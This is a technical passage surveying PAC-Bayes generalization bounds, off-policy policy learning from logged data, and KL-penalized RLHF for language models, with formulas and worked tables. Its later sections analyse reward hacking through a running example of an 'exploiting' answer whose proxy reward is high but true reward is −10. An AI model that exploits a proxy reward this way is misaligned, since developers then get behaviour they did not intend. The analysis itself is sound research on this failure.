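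Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues showed that minimizing this bound is equivalent to minimizing a weighted sum of the empirical risk and the KL term, with weights that depend on the data. The optimal Q is therefore again a Gibbs posterior, with λ = n log(γ/(γ − 1)), where γ > 1 determines the weights. When the empirical risk is large compared with the right side of Seeger's inequality, γ is large and λ is small relative to n. When the empirical risk is close to zero, γ is close to 1 and λ can exceed n.

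Catoni's monograph of 2007 contains a second bound, tighter than his first:

E_Q[R] ≤ ( 1 − exp( −[ λE_Q[r] + KL(Q‖P) + log(1/ε) ]/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

The bound's right side increases with λE_Q[r] + KL(Q‖P), so the Gibbs posterior minimizes it for any λ fixed in advance. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved a version that holds for all λ at once, but with a larger logarithmic term of the same kind as in Seeger's bound. A learner can use this version to update Q and λ in turn, although finding the best λ overall is harder because the bound is not convex in λ.

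The next table gives these bounds for 1,000 predictors and 10,000 observations, with Q concentrated on a single predictor whose empirical risk is either 0 or 0.1.

| Bound | Limit on risk if empirical risk is 0 | Limit on risk if empirical risk is 0.1 | λ of the Gibbs minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni's first, λ = 890 | 0.022 | 0.122 | fixed in advance |
| McAllester | 0.028 | 0.128 | set by the data |
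| Seeger, with Maurer's constant | 0.0015 | 0.117 | set by the data |
| Catoni's second, λ = 890 | 0.012 | 0.116 | fixed in advance |
| Catoni's second, λ = 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.152 | fixed in advance |

Catoni's second bound can be slightly tighter than Seeger's if the learner guesses a suitable λ, but no single guess is good for both levels of empirical risk. The best bound therefore depends on what the learner knows beforehand.

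Alquier reports the results of such refinements for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy used Seeger's bound with a carefully chosen prior and trained the network to minimize the bound directly. They obtained error bounds between 0.16 and 0.22 on a standard set of handwritten digits, where the actual error was around 0.03. Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors later obtained a bound of 0.0279 on the same digits, with a test error of about 0.02. The tightest bound in their experiments was by Thiemann and co-authors. It relaxes Seeger's bound to make it easier to minimize, and the Q that minimizes it is also a Gibbs posterior.

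### Other divergences give other rules

All of these bounds use KL divergence to measure distance from the prior, and all lead to exponential tilting. PAC-Bayes bounds can also use other measures. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence* (Bégin, Germain and colleagues, 2016) breaks the usual proof into four successive inequalities, so that one can replace a single step. It derives a family of bounds that use the Rényi divergence, which depends on the average of a power of the density ratio.

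Alquier's tutorial includes a bound with the chi-squared divergence, the variance of the density ratio under the prior. It requires only that the variance of the loss is at most some number κ for every hypothesis. The proof is short. Let w = Q/P be the density ratio. The average of R − r under Q equals the average of w(R − r) under P, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

√( E_P[w²] ) × √( E_P[(R − r)²] ).

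The first factor equals √(1 + χ²(Q‖P)). In the second factor, E_P[(R − r)²] averages at most κ/n over samples, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds κ/(nε) with probability at most ε. Hence, with probability at least 1 − ε, for every Q,

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + √( κ(1 + χ²(Q‖P))/(nε) ).

The proof uses no exponential moment, and the minimizer is not an exponential. Minimizing over density ratios that are non-negative and average to one gives

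Q(θ) proportional to P(θ) × max( μ − r(θ), 0 ),

where the cutoff μ solves E_P[ max(μ − r, 0)² ] = κ/(nε). The weight of a hypothesis falls in a straight line as its empirical risk rises, and hypotheses above the cutoff get no probability at all. The Gibbs posterior, by contrast, gives positive probability to everything the prior allows. Substituting the minimizer back into the bound shows that its lowest value is μ itself. So this rule excludes every hypothesis whose empirical risk is higher than the guarantee on the average true risk.

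More generally, suppose the penalty added to the empirical risk increases with E_P[w^α] for some α > 1, as a penalty based on the Rényi divergence does. The best weights are then proportional to max(μ − r, 0)^(1/(α − 1)), and they become exponential only in the limit as α approaches 1.

PAC-Bayes theory does not establish exponential tilting as the correct response to sampling error. The exponential comes from pairing KL divergence with an exponential moment in the variational formula, and a proof that starts from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a different rule. KL divergence is still preferable in practice when losses are bounded, because it gives a much smaller margin. For 1,000 equally weighted predictors and a Q on one of them, 1 + χ²(Q‖P) is 1,000, while the KL divergence is 6.9. In the example with 10,000 observations, the margin is 0.71 under the chi-squared bound and 0.022 under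 the KL bound. However, the chi-squared bound applies to losses with tails too heavy for any exponential moment to exist.

### A low bound and a low risk

The Gibbs posterior minimizes an upper bound on the risk, but the distribution with the lowest bound may not have the lowest risk. A distribution concentrated on the best hypothesis has the lowest risk, but the learner does not know which hypothesis is best. The bound also does not show that the Gibbs posterior beats simpler methods. With 1,000 equally weighted predictors, Alquier obtains the same guarantee for the Gibbs posterior as for choosing the predictor with the lowest empirical risk. The Gibbs posterior's guarantee improves slightly when several predictors do well. For example, if ten predictors tie for the lowest empirical risk and the others are far behind, the margin at λ = 890 falls from 0.022 to 0.020.

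Alquier also points out that a bad choice of λ affects the two methods differently. Choosing the predictor with the lowest empirical risk does not involve λ, so a bad value only weakens the guarantee. For the Gibbs posterior, λ determines which predictors the learner uses. If the bound is loose, the λ that minimizes it will probably perform badly.

The gap between true and empirical risk is known exactly for the Gibbs posterior, at least on average. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, proved that

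E[R − r] = I_SKL / λ.

Here I_SKL, the symmetrized KL information, measures how strongly the chosen hypothesis depends on the sample. It is the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the joint distribution of sample and hypothesis and the product of their marginal distributions. The proof uses the logarithm of the Gibbs posterior, which is log P(θ) − λr(θ) minus a normalizing term that depends only on the sample. I_SKL equals the average of this logarithm over pairs drawn from the joint distribution minus its average over independent pairs. The prior and normalizing terms have the same average in both cases and cancel, which leaves λ times the gap. The result requires neither independent observations nor a bounded loss.

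It follows that the average gap is never negative, so the Gibbs posterior's average loss on its sample is no higher than its average loss on new data. For independent observations and losses between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues also show that the average gap is at most λ/(2n). A stronger penalty (a smaller λ) lowers this bound.

However, a small gap does not guarantee a low risk. When λ = 0, the gap is zero because the learner ignores the data. Aminian and colleagues derive formulas for estimating an unknown mean under squared loss with a Gaussian prior. The table applies them to 100 observations with variance 1 and a prior that also has variance 1 and is centred one unit from the true mean.

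| λ | Average gap between true and empirical risk | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 1.75 |
| 50 | 0.0198 | 1.02 |
| No penalty | 0.020 | 1.01 |

Without a penalty, the gap is largest but the true risk is lowest. With a penalty, the learner draws its estimate at random, and in this problem the randomness raises the true risk more than the prior's influence lowers it. If the learner used the average of the Gibbs posterior instead of a random draw, λ = 50 would do very slightly better than no penalty.

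## Learning a policy from logged decisions

PAC-Bayes bounds usually concern predictors, but researchers have also used them to choose actions in off-policy learning, where a learner uses the recorded decisions of one policy to find a better one. For example, a news website may know which articles it recommended and which ones readers clicked on, and want to use those records to recommend better articles without first trying every idea on its readers. In this setting, the KL term penalizes departures from past behaviour.

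### Estimating a policy that nobody has tried

Each of the n records contains a context x (what the site knew about the reader), the action a that the logging policy π0 chose, the probability p of that choice, and the observed reward U. The record does not show the reward another action would have produced. In what follows, rewards lie between 0 and 1.

To estimate the expected reward of a new policy π, the learner multiplies each recorded reward by the density ratio between the two policies:

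Û(π) = (1/n) Σ U_i × π(a_i|x_i)/p_i.

This is the importance-weighted estimate. It is right on average because the logging policy takes action *a* with probability π0(a|x), which cancels the denominator:

Σ π0(a|x) × [π(a|x)/π0(a|x)] × U(x,a) = Σ π(a|x) U(x,a).

The cancellation requires π0 to give some probability to every action that π might take.

Rare actions make the estimate very noisy. Suppose the website recommends its main article 95% of the time and each of fifty others 0.1% of the time. Readers click on the main article in 80% of cases and on any of the others in 50%. We use 1,000 records to estimate the click rate if the site always recommended one of the rare articles. Each recorded click on that article adds 1/(1,000 × 0.001) = 1 to the estimate. The true value is 0.5, but the estimate is 0 in 61% of data sets, 1 in 30%, and 2 or more in the remaining 9%. Its standard deviation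 is 0.71, about 45 times what it would be if the site had shown the article to all 1,000 readers.

The optimizer's curse is severe here, and a learner that picks the article with the highest estimate will almost always choose badly. The main article's estimate is close to 0.8, and the chance that at least one of the fifty others has an estimate of 2 or more is about 99%.

The variance depends on how far the new policy is from the logging policy. For rewards of at most 1, the average squared weighted reward is at most the average squared density ratio, which equals 1 + χ²(π‖π0). This bound is about 1.05 for a policy that always recommends the main article and 1,000 for one that always recommends a rare article.

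### Truncation and its bias

A common remedy is to replace p with max(p, τ) for some threshold τ, which gives an estimate Û_τ in which no density ratio exceeds 1/τ. With τ = 0.01, each click on a rare article adds only 0.1. The estimate for a rare article then averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.07, the main article's estimate doesn't change, and the learner chooses the main article.

Truncation introduces bias, since 0.05 is far below the true value of 0.5. If readers clicked on one of the rare articles every time, its estimate would average only 0.1, and the learner would miss it. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that truncation can only lower the estimate, so on average the learner does not overrate any policy. This depends on rewards being non-negative. If the log recorded a rare action's harm as a negative reward, truncation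 would make the action look less harmful than it was.

### Penalizing the variance

In 2015, Swaminathan and Joachims introduced counterfactual risk minimization, the starting point for most later work. "Counterfactual" refers to the question of what would have happened under a different policy. They derived a bound that contains the sample variance V̂(π) of the weighted rewards, and their method maximizes

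Û_τ(π) − c √( V̂(π)/n ),

where c > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

In the website case without truncation, a rare article with two recorded clicks has an estimate of 2 and a square-root term of 1.41. The main article has an estimate of 0.8 and a square-root term of 0.014, so it wins if c is above about 0.86. In about half of all data sets, however, some rare article gets three or more clicks, and c must then exceed about 1.28 for the main article to win.

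The original bound also contains a measure of how large and varied the set of candidate policies is. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022) object in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* that nobody can compute this quantity even for simple sets of policies, so users replace it with a c that they tune. The guarantee then no longer holds. Tuning also compares candidate policies on held-out records using the same kind of noisy estimate that the penalty was meant to guard against.

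### A policy as a distribution over rules

London and Sandler replaced the incomputable term with a KL divergence. They treat a policy as a distribution Q over deterministic rules, each of which assigns one action to every context. To act, the system draws a rule h from Q and follows it, so

π_Q(a|x) = the probability under Q that h(x) = a.

Sakhi and colleagues later proved that every policy can be written this way. The rules serve as the PAC-Bayes hypotheses, and the policy is the posterior.

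The prior P must not depend on the data, but it can be the distribution that generated the data. The site fixed its logging policy before collecting any records, so that policy is a valid prior.

PAC-Bayes bounds of the standard kind need a loss between 0 and 1. London and Sandler use 1 − τ × (truncated weighted reward), which stays in that range because no weight exceeds 1/τ. They apply a version of McAllester's bound to this loss and divide by τ. Stated for rewards, and with K = KL(Q‖P) + log(n/ε), the result is that with probability at least 1 − ε, for every Q,

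U(π_Q) ≥ Û_τ(π_Q) − √( 2(1/τ − Û_τ(π_Q)) K / (τ(n − 1)) ) − 2K/(τ(n − 1)).

Truncation bias does not invalidate the bound, since it only makes the right side smaller. A second theorem holds for all values of τ at once, with larger constants, so the learner may choose τ after looking at the recorded probabilities.

The guarantee is weak. The margin is roughly √(2K/n)/τ unless the estimated reward is close to its maximum of 1/τ. London and Sandler's experiments on clothing images used τ = 0.01 and 59,000 records. For an estimated reward of 0.5 and a KL divergence of zero, the margin is about 2.2, even though the reward itself cannot exceed 1.

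### From the KL term to a distance between parameters

To get a usable method from the bound, London and Sandler chose mixed logit policies, for which the KL term is simple. A softmax policy with parameters θ takes action *a* in context *x* with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x,a)), where φ(x,a) is a list of d features of the context and action. A mixed logit policy first draws θ from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in each direction, then acts as the softmax policy with that θ. Mixed logit policies fit the PAC-Bayes framework because sampling from a softmax is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each action's score, θ·φ(x,a), and taking the action with the highest total.

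Suppose the logging policy is a softmax with parameters μ0. The prior is then a Gaussian centred on μ0 with variance σ0². The Gumbel noise is the same under P and Q and drops out, which leaves, for σ ≤ σ0,

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ‖μ − μ0‖²/(2σ0²) + (d/2) log(σ0²/σ²).

For a fixed σ, only the squared distance between the new parameters and the old ones depends on μ. The learner therefore maximizes

(estimated reward) − ‖μ − μ0‖² / (σ0² τ(n − 1)).

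London and Sandler call this logging policy regularization. The more familiar penalty on ‖μ‖² corresponds to a prior centred on zero, whose average policy chooses actions uniformly at random. As in other PAC-Bayes results, the penalty shrinks as the number of records grows.

The theory supports the form of this penalty much better than its strength. London and Sandler use a looser bound to remove the square root from the objective, and at τ = 0.01 this bound guarantees only that the risk (one minus the expected reward) is at most about 149. In practice they set the strength by cross-validation, which amounts to tuning σ0².

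They also derive a version that replaces the probability of each recorded action with its logarithm. Training then becomes an ordinary weighted classification problem with a single best solution.

### An unknown logging policy

When the learner doesn't know μ0, or the old system used different features, London and Sandler first fit a softmax policy to the logged actions, ignoring the rewards, to get an estimate μ̂0. They then train the new policy on the same records, using the rewards and penalizing the policy's distance from μ̂0.

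The prior may not depend on the data, so London and Sandler centre it on the average of μ̂0 over all data sets that the logging policy might have produced. This average is an unknown but fixed vector. The fitting procedure is stable, meaning that changing one record moves μ̂0 only slightly, so μ̂0 is close to its average with high probability. The bound can therefore use the distance from μ̂0, plus a correction that shrinks as 1/√n. The weights still require the recorded probabilities p, and London and Sandler offer no guarantee for replacing those with estimates.

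### Results on images

London and Sandler tested the methods on Fashion-MNIST (70,000 images of clothing in 10 categories) and CIFAR-100 (60,000 images of objects in 100 categories). They trained a logging policy on 1,000 labelled images and used it to choose a label for each of the other training images. A correct label had a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. For each image, the learner was given only the chosen label, its probability and the reward. The table gives the expected reward on test images, averaged over ten repetitions.

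| Method | Penalty | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | none | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| Truncated estimate | distance from zero | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| Swaminathan and Joachims's method | variance | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| Truncated estimate | distance from logging policy | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Logarithmic version | distance from logging policy | 0.798 | 0.614 |
| Logarithmic version | distance from estimated logging policy | 0.798 | 0.614 |

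On Fashion-MNIST, the variance penalty and the two penalties based on the known logging policy did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences. On CIFAR-100, the methods that ignored the logging policy's parameters did worse than the logging policy itself, while the others improved on it greatly.

Variance is probably not the whole explanation for the CIFAR-100 result, because the variance penalty addresses variance directly and still failed. The logging policy had learned from 1,000 correct labels, and a penalty that holds the new policy near it keeps some of what was learned. London and Sandler give a similar explanation. They also found that this penalty's advantage over the ordinary one disappeared as they made the logging policy more random, and that it did harm when the logging policy was worse than random. Staying close to the logging policy therefore helps both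 by reducing variance and by retaining what the logging policy learned, but the second benefit requires a good logging policy.

### Guarantees tight enough to use

Sakhi and colleagues wanted a bound that a firm could use to decide whether to replace its logging policy. The firm would find the policy with the highest guaranteed reward and deploy it only if that guarantee exceeded the logging policy's reward. Otherwise it would keep the logging policy and collect more data. This procedure doesn't require tuning a penalty, but it is useful only if the bound is tight.

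They start from Catoni's second bound. With K = KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/ε), it gives

U(π_Q) ≥ max over λ > 0 of ( exp(τλÛ_τ(π_Q) − K/n) − 1 ) / ( τ(e^λ − 1) ).

They prove that this guarantee is never worse than one of London and Sandler's type, and its margin can be much smaller. With 57,000 records, τ = 0.1, an estimated reward of 0.5 and a failure probability of 5%, the margin falls from 0.18 to 0.04 when the KL divergence is zero. When the KL divergence is 100, the margin falls from 0.64, which makes the guarantee worthless, to 0.12.

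The new margin improves on the old one in its dependence on truncation, with a factor of about 1/√τ replacing 1/τ. Sakhi and colleagues describe the margin as shrinking in proportion to 1/n, but that cannot be right in general, because the estimate fluctuates by order 1/√n even for a policy fixed in advance.

Their other bound penalizes the KL divergence and a variance term, which the learner can compute from the two policies without rewards. It also subtracts a constant, such as one half, from every reward before weighting and adds it back after. This reduces the variance, but the bound must then include part of the truncation bias.

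They tested the bounds on four data sets with 10 to 101 possible actions and about 29,000 to 154,000 logged contexts. London and Sandler's type of bound never guaranteed an improvement on the logging policy. The Catoni-type bound usually did, but it sometimes failed when the logging policy strongly favoured a few actions. The variance-based bound, with one half subtracted, guaranteed an improvement in every case. The bounds with the best guarantees also produced the policies that did best on test data.

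Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) report a similar success in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*. An offline PAC-Bayes method learned randomized neural-network policies with competitive rewards and informative guarantees. The bounds they tested for online learning, where the system learns while it acts, were loose.

By this time there were several alternatives to truncation, and each came with its own bound and penalty. If one method beat another, nobody could tell whether the estimate or the penalty deserved the credit. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning with Regularized Importance Sampling*, derived one bound for all of them. Its margin is

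√(K₁/(2n)) + K₂/(λn) + (λ/2)V + B.

K₁ and K₂ are the KL divergence plus logarithmic terms, V is the average squared weight, computed once with the rewards and once without, and B limits the bias from modifying the weights. The first term accounts for seeing only n contexts, and the two terms with λ account for the randomness of the logged actions. If the weights are bounded, choosing λ = 1/√n makes every term except B shrink as 1/√n.

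This bound limits errors in both directions, and Aouali and colleagues explain why that is useful. An estimate of zero for every policy satisfies a one-sided guarantee because it never overrates a policy, but it is uninformative. With a two-sided margin, the learner can choose the policy that maximizes the estimate minus the margin. That policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the best policy's margin, so the estimate can be poor for bad policies as long as it is accurate for the best one.

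Aouali and colleagues tested the bounds on images of handwritten digits and clothing, using the same truncated estimate for each. Optimizing the new bound gave better policies than optimizing the bounds of London and Sandler or of Sakhi and colleagues, except when the logging policy was almost uniform. Aouali and colleagues also tried a simpler objective with separately tuned penalties on parameter distance, variance and bias. It performed identically to London and Sandler's penalty on distance alone, which suggests that the variance and bias terms matter more for the guarantee than for the learned policy.

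### Building caution into the estimate

A learner can also be cautious without an explicit penalty. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, divide by p + γ instead of p, for a small γ > 0, and choose the policy with the highest estimate. This is called the implicit exploration estimate because adding γ acts like mixing some uniform exploration into the logging policy.

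Their argument uses an asymmetry. Weighted rewards cannot be negative, so the extreme errors are all overestimates. Adding γ limits these, and with M candidate policies, no estimate exceeds the true value by more than log(M/ε)/(2γn), with probability at least 1 − ε. This margin is the same for every policy, so subtracting it would not change which one wins. Underestimates can be larger, and they depend on how well the log covers the policy in question. Gabbianelli and colleagues measure this with the smoothed coverage ratio

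C_γ(π) = E[ Σ π(a|x) U(x,a) / (π0(a|x) + γ) ],

where the sum is over actions and the average over contexts. For a suitable γ, the chosen policy's expected reward falls short of any competitor π* by at most

(2C_γ(π*) + 1) √( log(2M/ε)/n ).

In the website case, with 51 candidate articles and a failure probability of 5%, γ is about 0.087. The coverage ratio for the main article is 0.77, so the learner loses at most 0.22 relative to always recommending it. For a rare article, the ratio is 5.7 and the bound exceeds 1, so there is no guarantee that the learner would find that article if it were the best.

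The guarantee improves when the policy takes actions that appear often in the log. Imitating the logging policy is one way to do this, but there are others. The coverage ratio is 1.02 for an exact copy of the logging policy and lower for a policy that always recommends the main article, so the ratio does not measure distance from the logging policy.

Unlike most earlier guarantees, the new bound does not require the logging policy to give every action at least some minimum probability in every context. Gabbianelli and colleagues show the practical difference on a data set of a million records describing letters of the alphabet. Some of their logging policies gave certain actions probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An earlier method that subtracts a multiple of the summed density ratios became extremely sensitive to that multiple, while implicit exploration and plain truncation worked well for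 a wide range of settings.

For infinitely many policies they add a KL term and maximize the estimate minus KL(Q‖P)/λ, with λ = 2γn. The solution is the Gibbs posterior over policies. Apart from a term for the failure probability, its shortfall against any distribution Q* over policies is at most

KL(Q*‖P)/(γn) + 2γC_γ(Q*).

With γ = 1/√n, the penalty strength 1/λ falls from 0.016 for 1,000 records to 0.0005 for a million. So the formula for KL-penalized choice arises in a decision problem, but the KL divergence compares distributions over whole policies, and the penalty is there because the log is finite.

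*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) improves on this guarantee. It replaces each weighted reward z with log(1 + sz)/s for a small number s, which compresses large values and leaves small ones almost unchanged. With s = 0.1, a weighted reward of 1,000 becomes 46, and one of 1.05 becomes 1.00. To select from a finite set of policies, the learner again needs only the estimate, because the remaining terms in the bound are the same for every policy. The guarantee requires the logged data to cover only the best policy's actions, and it matches the known lower limit for cautious methods of this kind.

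*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in the PAC-Bayes version of that method. The bound assumes a single batch of data, so a firm cannot use it to retrain on all its past records whenever a new batch arrives. Its variance-like term also does not vanish when the logging policy is already optimal. The paper changes the objective and the estimate to get a sequential method that converges faster.

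Work by Xiao and co-authors, cited by Gabbianelli and colleagues, gives a reason to be careful about all of these results. It shows that in the simplest case, with no contexts, cautious, greedy and even optimistic learners all satisfy the usual standard of worst-case optimality. Cautious methods have the more specific advantage that they tend to do well whenever the log covers a good policy well. Whether this is the right property to aim for depends on how good the logging policy was.

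### Penalizing the divergence between action distributions

The KL terms so far compare distributions over rules, parameters or policies. In *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data*, Aminian, Behnamnia and colleagues (2024) instead penalize KL(π‖π0) between action distributions, averaged over contexts. This gives the objective of KL-penalized choice, with the logging policy π0 as the reference. They also consider the reverse, KL(π0‖π).

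Their motive is partly practical. An advertising server may lose its connection and record which advertisements it showed but not whether anyone clicked. These records can't be used to estimate rewards, but they still help to estimate the KL penalty, which does not involve rewards.

The justification runs through variance. For rewards between 0 and 1 and truncation at τ, the variance of a weighted reward is at most

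1 + (1/τ) √( M/2 ),

where M is the smaller of the two KL divergences. Combining this with Bernstein's inequality, which turns a limit on the variance into a limit on the error, gives a margin that grows with the fourth root of M. This bound has no term for the number of policies searched. It therefore applies to a policy fixed in advance, and does not by itself cover one that the learner picked because it scored well.

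Truncation is essential to the argument because the KL divergence can be low even when the density ratio is very high. If the new policy raises one action's probability from one in a million to 0.01, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. Without truncation, such a policy is very hard to evaluate. Aminian, Behnamnia and colleagues have a bound for untruncated weights, but it assumes that extreme weighted rewards are rare.

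For softmax policies, London and Sandler show that a small distance between parameters guarantees a small KL divergence between action distributions. The converse is false, so PAC-Bayes bounds that use KL(Q‖P) do not apply to a penalty on action distributions.

Either penalty also limits how much the learner can gain, by the square-root bound on averages. London and Sandler's policy raised the reward on Fashion-MNIST from 0.51 to 0.80, which requires an average KL divergence of at least 0.16.

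### What staying near the logging policy achieves

The off-policy results give a sound reason to stay near the logging policy, or at least among the actions it took often. The log contains many rewards for those actions, so the estimate Û(π) is close to the expected logged reward U(π). The results assume that the logged reward is what the designer wants.

If the log came from the running example of the ordinary, good and exploiting answers, a million records would contain about 1,000 exploits, each with a recorded reward of 2. The importance-weighted estimate for always choosing the exploit would be 2.00, give or take 0.06. That estimate would be accurate for the proxy reward, but the exploit's true reward is −10. With only 1,000 records, the exploit would appear about once, and truncation would probably keep the learner from choosing it. This protection comes from the shortage of data and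 disappears as the log grows.

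## PAC-Bayes bounds for language models trained on rewards

A language model trained on rewards generates new responses as it learns, so it does not depend on data recorded from an old policy. But it learns from a finite set of prompts and may perform better on those than on new ones. PAC-Bayes bounds give an upper limit on this gap. Both the bounds and the usual training objective contain a KL term, but the two terms measure different things.

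### Response KL and parameter KL

Below, "response KL" means KL(π‖π0), the divergence in the training penalty, and "parameter KL" means KL(Q‖P), the divergence in PAC-Bayes bounds.

To relate the two, let π_Q be the averaged policy: draw a parameter setting θ from Q, then draw a response from the model with that setting. Define π_P from P in the same way. For any prompt, the chain rule for KL divergence gives

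KL(Q‖P) = KL(π_Q‖π_P) + E_a[ KL( Q(θ|a) ‖ P(θ|a) ) ].

Here *a* is a response from π_Q, and Q(θ|a) is the distribution of the parameters given that response. The last term is never negative, so the response KL of the averaged policy is at most the parameter KL. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the KL divergence between them.

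If π_P is the reference model, a small parameter KL therefore guarantees a small response KL. The converse is false. Suppose there are a million yes-or-no prompts whose correct answers follow no pattern. Each hypothesis is a list of answers to all of them, and P is uniform over these lists, so the reference model answers at random. The learner sees the correct answers to 1,000 prompts and makes Q uniform over the lists that match those answers.

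The parameter KL is 1,000 × log 2 ≈ 693. The response KL is log 2 ≈ 0.69 on each of the 1,000 training prompts and zero on the rest. The policy has a perfect score on the training prompts and an expected score of about 0.50 on new ones. With a failure probability of 5%, McAllester's bound has a margin of 0.59 and guarantees a score of at least 0.41, which is correct but too low to be useful. If we put the response KL of 0.69 into the formula instead, the margin would be 0.06 and the lower bound would be 0.94, far above the expected score of about 0.50. The parameter KL grows with each answer the model memorizes, but the response KL stays low because it is an average over prompts.

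The inequality also applies only to the averaged policy. If Q = P in this example, the parameter KL is zero, but any single list always gives the same answer to a prompt and so has a response KL of 0.69. Developers normally penalize the response KL of a single model, which a small parameter KL does not limit.

### Three errors in RLHF

Tang and colleagues derive bounds for RLHF that contain both KL terms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the trainer samples n prompts and k responses to each. For each response, the trainer computes the log ratio ℓ = log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) and clips it to [−c, c], giving ℓ_c. The empirical objective is the average, over all sampled responses, of the proxy reward minus βℓ_c. The target is the expected true reward minus β times the exact response KL.

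The difference between the two is at most the sum of three errors. For a policy fixed in advance, the sampling error is, with probability at least 1 − ε, at most

(1 + 2βc) × [ √( log(4/ε)/(2n) ) + √( log(4/ε)/(2nk) ) ].

The first square root comes from having finitely many prompts and the second from having finitely many responses to each. The factor 1 + 2βc is the width of the interval that contains each response's score. The reward-shift error comes from the reward model and is at most

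√( 1 + χ²(D_π‖D_train) ) × √( E_train[Δ²] ),

where D_train is the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model was trained, and D_π is the distribution that the new policy produces. The KL-clipping error is at most

β E_π[ |ℓ − ℓ_c| ],

the penalty strength times the average amount that clipping removes.

A trained policy depends on the data, so Tang and colleagues then let the trainer choose a distribution Q over parameters after seeing the data. The log(4/ε) in the sampling error becomes KL(Q‖P) + log(8/ε). The other two errors become averages over Q and do not include KL(Q‖P).

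Their proof has a gap because they prove the inequality for one fixed λ and then choose the best λ separately for each Q. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues found the same mistake in two earlier papers. Adding a logarithmic term, like the one in McAllester's bound, would fix this without changing which errors depend on the parameter KL.

The parameter KL can be small when the developer only chooses among a few saved models. Suppose the developer saves 20 versions of a model during training and picks the one that scores best on fresh prompts. If the prior gives each version equal probability, the parameter KL is log 20 ≈ 3.0. For 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, ε = 0.05 and 1 + 2βc = 2, this choice raises the limit on the sampling error from 0.044 to 0.060.

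For the training process as a whole, Tang and colleagues approximate the late stage of stochastic gradient descent by a Gaussian distribution around the optimum. Every parameter then adds to the parameter KL. Even if the prior has the same centre as this Gaussian and is only twice as wide, each parameter adds 0.32. For a model with four billion parameters, the total is about 1.3 billion, and the bound on the sampling error stays above 1 unless there are more than 600 million prompts.

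### The reward-shift error

The first factor in the reward-shift error, the coverage coefficient, is large when the policy often gives responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. The second factor is the root-mean-square proxy error on that training data. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the density ratio and the proxy error, as in the chi-squared PAC-Bayes bound.

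We can calculate this limit for the running example of the ordinary, good and exploiting answers, assuming the reward model's training data came from the reference. The exploit has a proxy error of 12 and a reference probability of 0.001, so the root-mean-square error is √0.144 ≈ 0.38.

| β | Response KL | Coverage coefficient | Limit on reward-shift error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.075 |
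| 0.5 | 0.476 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 2.657 | 10.3 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

The limit is loose for mild tilting and almost exact at β = 0.25, where the policy often chooses the exploit. In each row, the error is the same whether the trainer samples a thousand prompts or a billion.

A developer could not normally calculate these limits. The coverage coefficient depends on probabilities that the developer knows or can estimate, but the root-mean-square error depends on the true reward. Human judges usually state only which of two responses they prefer, and Tang and colleagues point out that such comparisons typically do not reveal this error. The problem would not fully disappear even if the developer could score individual answers correctly. In the running example, the entire error comes from the exploit, and a sample of 1,000 answers from the reference has a 37% chance of containing no exploit,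 in which case the developer would estimate the root-mean-square error to be zero.

More preference data can improve the reward model, and collecting the data from a policy closer to the current one can lower the coverage coefficient. Tang and colleagues do not derive how many comparisons a developer should collect.

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) similarly separates errors that shrink with data from errors that do not. In one of its examples, a system should report the probability that a patient needs urgent care, but a safety rule caps the number it may report. If the right probability is 0.9 and the cap is 0.5, the best permitted answer has a KL error of 0.37 even with unlimited data. A PAC-Bayes bound can limit the additional estimation error, but it cannot remove the 0.37.

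### The training penalty in these bounds

For a given policy, a larger penalty strength β raises the limits on both the sampling error and the clipping error, so any benefit from the penalty has to come from its effect on the policy. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference. This makes extreme log ratios rarer, so clipping may remove less, and it tends to lower the coverage coefficient if the reward model's training data came from the reference. But a low response KL does not guarantee a low coverage coefficient. In the earlier example, where an action's probability rises from one in a million to 0.01, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the coverage coefficient is about 10.

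Tang and colleagues therefore include the training penalty in both the objective and the target by assumption, rather than deriving it from PAC-Bayes theory. A policy could come very close to this target and still have a lower true reward than a policy trained with a different β.

The bounds can be used to choose the clipping threshold c. A lower c reduces the noise but distorts the objective more. The best threshold clips a fraction of responses equal to twice the sum of the two square roots in the sampling error, about 4.4% for the 10,000 prompts and four responses above. This fraction shrinks with more data. Tang and colleagues note that the rule is a heuristic when c is set from the same sample, because their theorems assume a fixed c.

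If every response takes the same amount of compute, sampling one response per prompt and using the rest of the budget for more prompts is best, because additional responses to the same prompt do not reduce the first square root. Reading a long prompt can take more compute than generating a response. If it takes eight times as much, four responses per prompt is optimal under the formula.

### Stability when the reward is exact

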